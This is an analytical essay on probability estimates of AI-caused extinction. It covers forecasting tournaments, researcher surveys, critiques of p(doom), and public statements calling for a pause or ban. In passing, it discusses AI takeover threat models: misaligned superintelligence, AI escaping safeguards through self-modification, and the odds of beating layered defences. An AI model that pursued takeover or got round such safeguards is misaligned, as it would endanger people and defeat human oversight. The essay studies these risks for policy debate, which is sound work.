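Nielsen suspects that cheap recipes for destroying the world exist, but he doesn't say how likely an AI is to use one. Governments that have to compare the risk from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war often want a probability. Several groups have tried to estimate one by asking AI experts or skilled forecasters.

### The 2022 tournament

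The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and similar dangers. Participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons, and they could earn money by persuading one another.

Paying forecasters for accuracy was harder, because nobody can wait until 2100 to be paid. For distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast. The idea is that hard work on a question moves everyone towards the truth, so people can best predict the others' forecasts by working hard on the question themselves. If there is too little evidence for hard work to help, the method only rewards people for knowing what their colleagues believe.

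The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction here included any fall in world population to below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the medians for extinction from any cause were 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters.

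Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They find this less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little danger of an embarrassing result, rather than methodically weighing faint clues about the future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

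The format may also have been at fault. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of the question.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, rather than when it would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to replace human labour completely. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it.

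Teams often gave low estimates because it would be hard to kill everybody. Some pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI protecting itself from its makers would have little reason to hunt these people down. This is a good argument against extinction from a deliberate attack, but a weaker one against extinction from the side effects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. For example, an AI that used up the oxygen would also kill people in the Sahara.

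The medians also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority. According to another comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The 3% median therefore comes from a small and unusual group of AI experts, and a different group might have given a very different figure.

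The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and one in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but expected a smaller one among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such questions. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

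### Surveys of AI researchers

In an early survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and playing Angry Birds. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions and found them "just right" as a whole.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Other respondents gave a median of 10% for the narrower case in which this happens because humans can't control advanced AI. The narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the two medians can't both be right.

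Most of the researchers who received the survey didn't answer it, and those who did may have been more interested in the risk than those who didn't. A large sample doesn't fix this. Averaging the answers cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that most respondents share.

### The questions that have resolved

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. For four tests of AI's abilities, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

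| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But they did not underestimate technology in general, and both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended existing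 trends.

The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had been more or less worried about extinction than the others, that would have been a reason to move toward their view. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a continuing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times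 the cost. Assuming it does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts and superforecasters on this panel now give similar forecasts of how much AI will matter. The experts gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will have had an impact comparable to the rise of humans, and the superforecasters gave 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations over the previous nine months, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Most people in both groups also expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. The update includes no estimate of extinction, so it doesn't show whether the groups have moved closer on that too.

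### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They accept such forecasting as an academic activity, but argue that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom and that nobody can justify these figures.

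They consider three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. They argue that no set of past cases is close enough to extinction from AI, for the same reasons that Alexander's two reference classes were unsatisfactory. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk. That forecast would cover current AI rather than the future systems people are worried about.

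A probability can also come from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids in a partly similar way. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and calculate how much energy would darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory covers technological progress, politics and the loss of control over an AI.

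That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, another quarter gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years but added that such numbers "are all just gut feelings". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate".

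People also disagree about whether a given estimate counts as optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't call anyone a techno-optimist whose estimate was more than about a thousandth of hers.

### Whether anyone can score a forecast of a rare event

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't justify trusting an unexplained estimate of extinction risk, even though people often trust unexplained forecasts on that basis. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never says less than 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of seeing F ahead under a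 common scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under another common rule, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

That conclusion is too strong. In the example, F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores is luck. If both answer the same questions, their answers differ only on rare events, and most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions are then enough. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

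A simpler check needs only one forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of that would have been

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

A tournament of rare events could expose people who exaggerate their probability. The institute employee who commented on the announcement said that forecasting low probabilities had barely been studied and that a project on it was under way.

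The rest of the argument is still serious, because a good forecasting record supports a new forecast only if the new question is enough like the old ones. Someone who correctly judges the chances of a dam bursting or a coup in a stable country might have no special insight into superhuman AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect existing estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster has a reason to round up. They accept that other biases may push estimates down but don't discuss them, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

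### Deciding without a number

Molly Hickman, who had co-written the tournament's paper before moving to Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make estimates but express them in words such as "negligible", which different people understand differently. Numbers also let others see how an opinion changes. In December 2021, when newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. Their estimate was 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded.

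Invasions have happened many times, so this example doesn't show that people can forecast something that has never happened. But numbers have another advantage, which one of Hickman's own examples illustrates by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a hugely disruptive cyberattack made possible by AI. If the attack happened, she suggests, this person might raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But then the risk by way of the attack alone would already have been

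0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

or ten times the original estimate for all routes together. A consistent person could go no higher than one in 10,000. If the example had used the words "tiny" and "small", nobody could have found the mistake.

The other main reply is that a government has to decide what to do whether or not it has a number. A precaution is worth its cost if

p × r × H > C

where p is the probability of extinction without the precaution, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, H is the harm and C is the cost. Suppose a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, and a precaution would remove 1% of the risk. If it costs $10 billion, it is worth having whenever p is above about one in 80,000. If it costs $10 trillion, p has to be above 1.25%.

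The tournament's superforecasters, its AI experts and even people far less worried than either group would approve the cheap precaution. The two groups would disagree about the expensive one, because its 1.25% threshold is between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3%. The unreliability of these estimates therefore matters little for cheap measures but a great deal for costly ones such as halting AI development. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. But a government that rejects the expensive precaution is still assuming that p or r is low.

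They make such a bet too when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They promised to argue for the claim in a later essay. There could be a good argument for it, for example that secret projects would be more dangerous than open ones, but the claim would still be a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no more past cases to support it than the forecasts they reject.

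Another reader noticed that p(doom) can be ambiguous about what people do to prevent the disaster. A p(doom) of 10% might mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after everything people will do to reduce it. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate the chance of it hitting Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway so that it will sell. Alexander's estimates of 20%, and of 50% if companies pursue only profitable safety measures, show how much the assumed level of prevention can matter.

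### Capabilities, social effects and extinction

People have made and tested many forecasts of AI's capabilities. The writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

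Some groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that one survey's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The main miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

Forecasters are also often overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked people questions about AI progress and had them give ranges they were 90% confident contained the answer. When asked how well AI would do in programming contests by 2027, people gave ranges so narrow and so different that at most half could be right.

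Forecasts of social effects are harder to score, because someone first has to define the effects. In 2024, a Metaculus forecast put the chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. The question's definition relied on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought a question defined that way meant little for policy. Revenue is easier to measure, though it doesn't show whether people are better off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenues of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and according to Todd, the companies had passed that figure by July.

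Extinction is different because nobody survives to observe it. If people are still alive in 2031, that counts against a forecaster who gave a 95% chance of extinction by 2030, but if everyone has died, nobody will be left to mark down a forecaster who gave a 1% chance. Any record that people keep can therefore count only against the pessimists, which is a reason to be careful with the familiar remark that every past prediction of doom has failed.

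An error about capabilities does affect estimates of extinction, but only to a limited extent. If extinction from AI requires superhuman AI, then

P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI arrives) × P(extinction | it arrives)

Faster progress than expected should raise the first factor, which can't exceed 1. The second factor depends on what goals such systems will have and whether people can control them. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% even when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. Fully correcting their pessimism about the pace of progress could therefore still leave the risk at roughly 1%.

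The speed of AI progress could also affect the second factor. If AI improves faster than expected, researchers have less time to make it safe, which raises the risk. But they also have more capable AI systems to help them, which may lower it. Which effect is larger depends on how hard alignment is, and that can't be determined from a record of benchmark scores.

An error in forecasting AI's capabilities is also only a partial guide to errors in forecasting its social effects. A system can pass an exam years before hospitals or law firms reorganise their work around it, so someone who underestimated AI's test scores could still be right that employment will change slowly, as Cowen expects.

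The errors about capabilities also do not show that AI's future is unforeseeable. If forecasters keep guessing too low, they can learn from it and raise their estimates. The program that beat individual forecasters in the tournament only extended existing trends. Errors that fell in both directions and that nobody could reduce would be stronger evidence of unforeseeability.

### A warning about the next three years

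Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the sentence he called his most important, in which he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton gave a similarly alarming message at the event.

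A few days later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said it would be significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions to slow them down. On the current course, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These figures are consistent with a 50% risk over three years, which averages about 21% a year, because he expected much of the danger to come after the first year.

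An AI takeover could happen without human extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. In September he had warned that "most people could die", as Semafor reports. But he also described a takeover that people survive, and called it the end of human self-determination.

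He told the audience that for most of them, the most likely cause of death was an AI accident. This claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the most likely cause can have a probability well below one half. Heart disease, for example, is the leading cause of death in the United States but accounts for only about a fifth of deaths.

To get from his estimate to a probability of extinction, one has to multiply it by the chance that a takeover would kill everyone:

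| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Chance of extinction, if takeover is a coin flip |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 47.5% |

Wells quotes no figure from the lectures for the left-hand column. The superforecasters' point about the Sahara and remote tribes applies to that column, since an AI that already controls the world might have no reason to look for the last few thousand people. The column matters much less under the broad definition of existential risk, because a permanent takeover would count even if nobody died.

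Unlike extinction, a takeover could leave people alive to see that the forecast was right. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, that will be weak evidence against Christiano's forecast. A sceptic who gave takeover a 1% chance would have given 99% to this outcome, and Christiano would have given it 50%, so the result would favour the sceptic by only about two to one. If governments do slow AI down, as Christiano hopes, his 50% forecast will not be tested, because it assumes they don't.

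## Three public statements, 2023 to 2025

Christiano's hope that governments will slow AI down has a history. Between March 2023 and October 2025, scientists and public figures signed three short texts asking for action on AI. The texts give different warnings, and only one is mainly about extinction.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it wasn't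 asking for an end to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

The letter's main reason was that laboratories were racing to build AI systems that even their makers could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter. The closest passage is a question about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter therefore relies mostly on a form of the unforeseeability claim, applied to systems that already existed and were far from superhuman.

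Understanding, predicting and controlling a system are different things. A beginner who can't predict a chess program's moves can still switch it off, and astronomers who can predict an asteroid's path may be unable to deflect it. Being unable to control a system is more dangerous than being unable to understand or predict it, and unpredictability matters mainly because it makes control harder.

Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories. Bengio signed too, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually reached 31,810, but the laboratories did not pause. They trained much more powerful systems, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

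### Confidence before building

The letter also sets out a general rule that developers should build powerful AI only once people are confident that it will do more good than harm and that its risks are manageable. Under this rule, the confidence must be well justified, and it must be greater for systems with larger potential effects.

The rule puts the burden of proof on developers. A software company can usually release a program and fix its faults later, while a drug company must first convince a regulator that its drug is safe enough. The letter's signatories wanted governments and companies to treat powerful AI more like a drug.

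A simple calculation shows how much confidence a developer would need. Suppose a system will bring a gain B with probability p, and otherwise a loss L, both compared with not building it. Building it is worthwhile on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (B + L)

| Possible loss compared with possible gain | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
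| 99 times as large | 99% |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% |

So larger effects call for more confidence only if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain. If a system could cure twice as many people but also injure twice as many, the confidence required would stay the same. Extinction is the clearest case of a loss that could outgrow the gain, because nobody recovers from it and it prevents all later generations from living. The letter's rule is therefore easiest to defend using the extinction claim, which the letter doesn't state.

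If strong unforeseeability is true, no developer could ever satisfy the rule, because nobody can have well-justified confidence about effects that are unknowable until the system exists. Six months of research wouldn't change that, so the pause would become a permanent ban. The opposite rule, that governments may stop AI only once they are confident that stopping it does more good than harm, would be just as impossible to satisfy, so no AI development could be stopped. The choice of which side has the burden of proof would therefore decide whether development is allowed.

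Ignorance alone can't justify putting the burden on developers, for much the same reason that Bostrom thought it gave people no reason to steer. The usual argument for doing so is that people can reverse a delay but not an extinction. This argument is good, but it assumes that extinction is possible. A delay can also do permanent harm, because people may die of diseases that AI would have cured, or a less careful country may build the system first.

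Developers could satisfy the rule under weak unforeseeability, just as an engineer can be confident that a bridge will stand without predicting every gust of wind. But it is hard to decide how much confidence is enough. The letter's standard is that safety protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and the precedent given in a footnote is an international principle that AI should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That principle is weaker, since most people consider the risk of driving reasonable without thinking that cars are safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

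People have now used systems more powerful than GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe on the scale the letter describes. This suggests that GPT-4 was too low a threshold. It doesn't refute the rule itself, because any rule that requires proof of safety will hold back some harmless systems to stop a dangerous one.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) followed on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority", like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The centre kept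 the statement short to make that easier.

The statement makes only the weakest version of the extinction claim. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it doesn't depend on AI being unpredictable or even superhuman. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main routes to extinction. In one, an AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival, which usually assumes AI of at least human ability. In the other, people cause the disaster by accident or by misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A biologist who worried about such misuse but considered superintelligence a fantasy could have signed the statement.

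To call something a priority, people need only think that its probability isn't negligible. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, extinction from AI would kill about 30 million people on average:

0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million

If strong unforeseeability is true, nobody can dismiss the risk from AI as negligible, and that would be enough to put it on a list with pandemics. But governments also need some way to reduce the risk, such as the arms treaties and direct telephone lines between leaders that they have for nuclear war. Under strong unforeseeability, they can't know whether a given precaution makes the risk from AI smaller or larger.

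The statement includes no call to stop building AI, so Altman and Hassabis could sign it and keep building AI. Some people believe the best way to reduce the risk is for a careful company to build powerful AI before a careless one does. Others want nobody to build it. Both groups could sign, so the signatures show wide agreement that the problem matters but very little about what the signers think should be done.

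Critics soon objected to making extinction risk a priority. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as examples of the "Distraction Argument" that talk of extinction adds to hype about AI and distracts from the harm it already does. They note that investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. If the critics were right, that would be a reason to talk less about extinction, but it would not be evidence that extinction is unlikely.

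### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists reach a broad consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this meant a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

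The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the signatories' fears, including economic upheaval, loss of human control, threats to civil liberties and possibly extinction. The Future of Life Institute also mentioned risks to national security. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Hinton, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among them. The Future of Life Institute collected more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and had 134,015 by August 2026. No government has imposed the ban, and companies are still trying to build superintelligence.

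This statement doesn't depend on either claim. Someone who considers extinction absurd could still sign it out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. The condition about public support has nothing to do with prediction, since people might reject a superintelligence even if everyone knew it was safe. The pause letter contained a similar idea, that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions for everyone else.

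The condition about scientific consensus assumes that scientists can establish safety before anyone builds the system. Under strong unforeseeability they can't, so the ban would never end. It would also never end if Yampolskiy is right that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is like building a perpetual-motion machine. Under weak unforeseeability, scientists might agree that the outcome will be safe even if they can't predict the AI's actions.

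Scientists have sometimes reached that kind of agreement about something unprecedented. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists used a well-tested theory of the nuclear reactions involved to calculate that the explosion couldn't set fire to the atmosphere. But in 1954 American physicists misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and a hydrogen bomb they expected to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT released about 15 million. No theory comparable to nuclear physics yet describes the goals that training gives an AI, so a consensus about superintelligence would have weaker support than either calculation had.

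Requiring a consensus prevents companies from certifying their own systems, whereas the pause letter said that "we" had to be confident without specifying who "we" were. It also lets a persistent minority keep the ban in place. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more. As long as that many experts hold such a view, there is no broad consensus on safety, whatever the median expert thinks.

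### Preparing for surprises

People can also prepare for consequences they can't foresee by making society more resilient. A hospital with its own generator doesn't need to predict whether a storm, a hacker or a faulty AI will cut off its electricity.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announces a new research organisation, STABL. Their chart has two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the time organisations need to change. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, since they look for safety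 mainly in slowing AI's progress. People in the opposite corner of the chart treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues count themselves among the people who take both seriously, a group they consider small. In medicine, for example, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply but also want to ask how to make the trials faster.

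They favour a wide range of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe would not protect people from the others. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) proposes a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where AI is being adopted faster than people can guard against its risks.

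Resilience works well against weak unforeseeability, because people can prepare for a blackout without knowing what will cause it. But it can't help after extinction, because nobody would be left to repair anything. A society that could repair 90% of the damage from blackouts, epidemics and cyberattacks would lose as much from extinction as a society that couldn't.

A defender of resilience can answer that many of the same measures also make extinction less likely. Faster vaccine production and more secure computer networks would obstruct an AI trying to kill everyone. An AI that had to get past five independent defences, with a 50% chance of beating each, would succeed about 3% of the time. If its chance against each were 90%, it would succeed 59% of the time, and a superhuman AI might also find a single weakness that all five share. How much resilience protects people from extinction therefore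 depends on how much stronger the AI is than the defences, and this is the question on which Kraus disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares.

Resilience also depends on getting some warning, because people improve their defences by learning from smaller failures. It needs something like what Swoboda and colleagues call the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", the idea that people will have later opportunities to step in. Kapoor and colleagues offer some evidence that progress will leave time for this. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between such work and tasks whose results are easy to check. Their evidence could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests with better models.

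Their position therefore includes a forecast that human and organisational change will set the pace. If they are wrong, preparations made at that pace will come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it wouldn't make the essay wrong.

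### Reasons people give on a podcast

Unlike the signatories of a short statement, guests on a three-hour podcast usually have to explain how they reached their conclusions. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analysed transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and April 2025. Two language models separately broke each argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models also labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and looked for the conflicts from which the other disagreements followed.

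In a revised version from September 2026, they grouped the chains about extinction and similar disasters by their reasoning. These are the pessimistic groups that bear most directly on the two claims:

| Line of reasoning | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | 14 | 12 |
| AI becomes too intelligent for people to control | 6 | 4 |
| People can't understand or predict alien AI minds | 5 | 4 |
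| Networked AIs form an uncontrollable intelligence | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown dangers make it rash to replace humans | 1 | 1 |

The first was the most common line of reasoning on either side, and it is close to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares.

The speakers rarely treated unpredictability alone as a sufficient reason for pessimism. In the chain about networked AIs, many systems combine into a whole that no designer fully understands, and the danger is that people can't foresee or control what it does. In the chain about alien minds, the AI can dominate people because they fail to predict it. Both dangers depend on the AI being powerful as well as unpredictable. The chain about unknown dangers, which only one speaker offered, comes closest to treating ignorance by itself as a reason for caution.

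Two optimists instead used unpredictability to argue that simple stories ending in extinction are implausible, since nobody can work out the behaviour of complex systems by a shortcut. This resembles Cowen's argument and has the same weakness, because it counts equally against simple stories in which everyone survives.

These counts describe the guests of one podcast, about 88% of whom were men, and they don't show which arguments are good. The models also have to supply premises that speakers leave unstated, and in the first version of the study about 96% of the chains contained at least one such premise. Two people checked a sample of the revised output and found no invented content, but the models could still have missed cases where a guest relied on unpredictability.

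Truong and colleagues conclude that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree mainly about whether advanced AI will develop properties that its designers can't anticipate, and much less about values. In the revised version, 40% of the underlying conflicts were about causes, 26% about forecasts, and 11% about what is good or bad.

The study traces the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three conflicts. First, LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can add safeguards as they go, while Yampolskiy expects that systems that keep modifying themselves will escape any safeguard. Second, LeCun thinks that good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and third, that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies to both points that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
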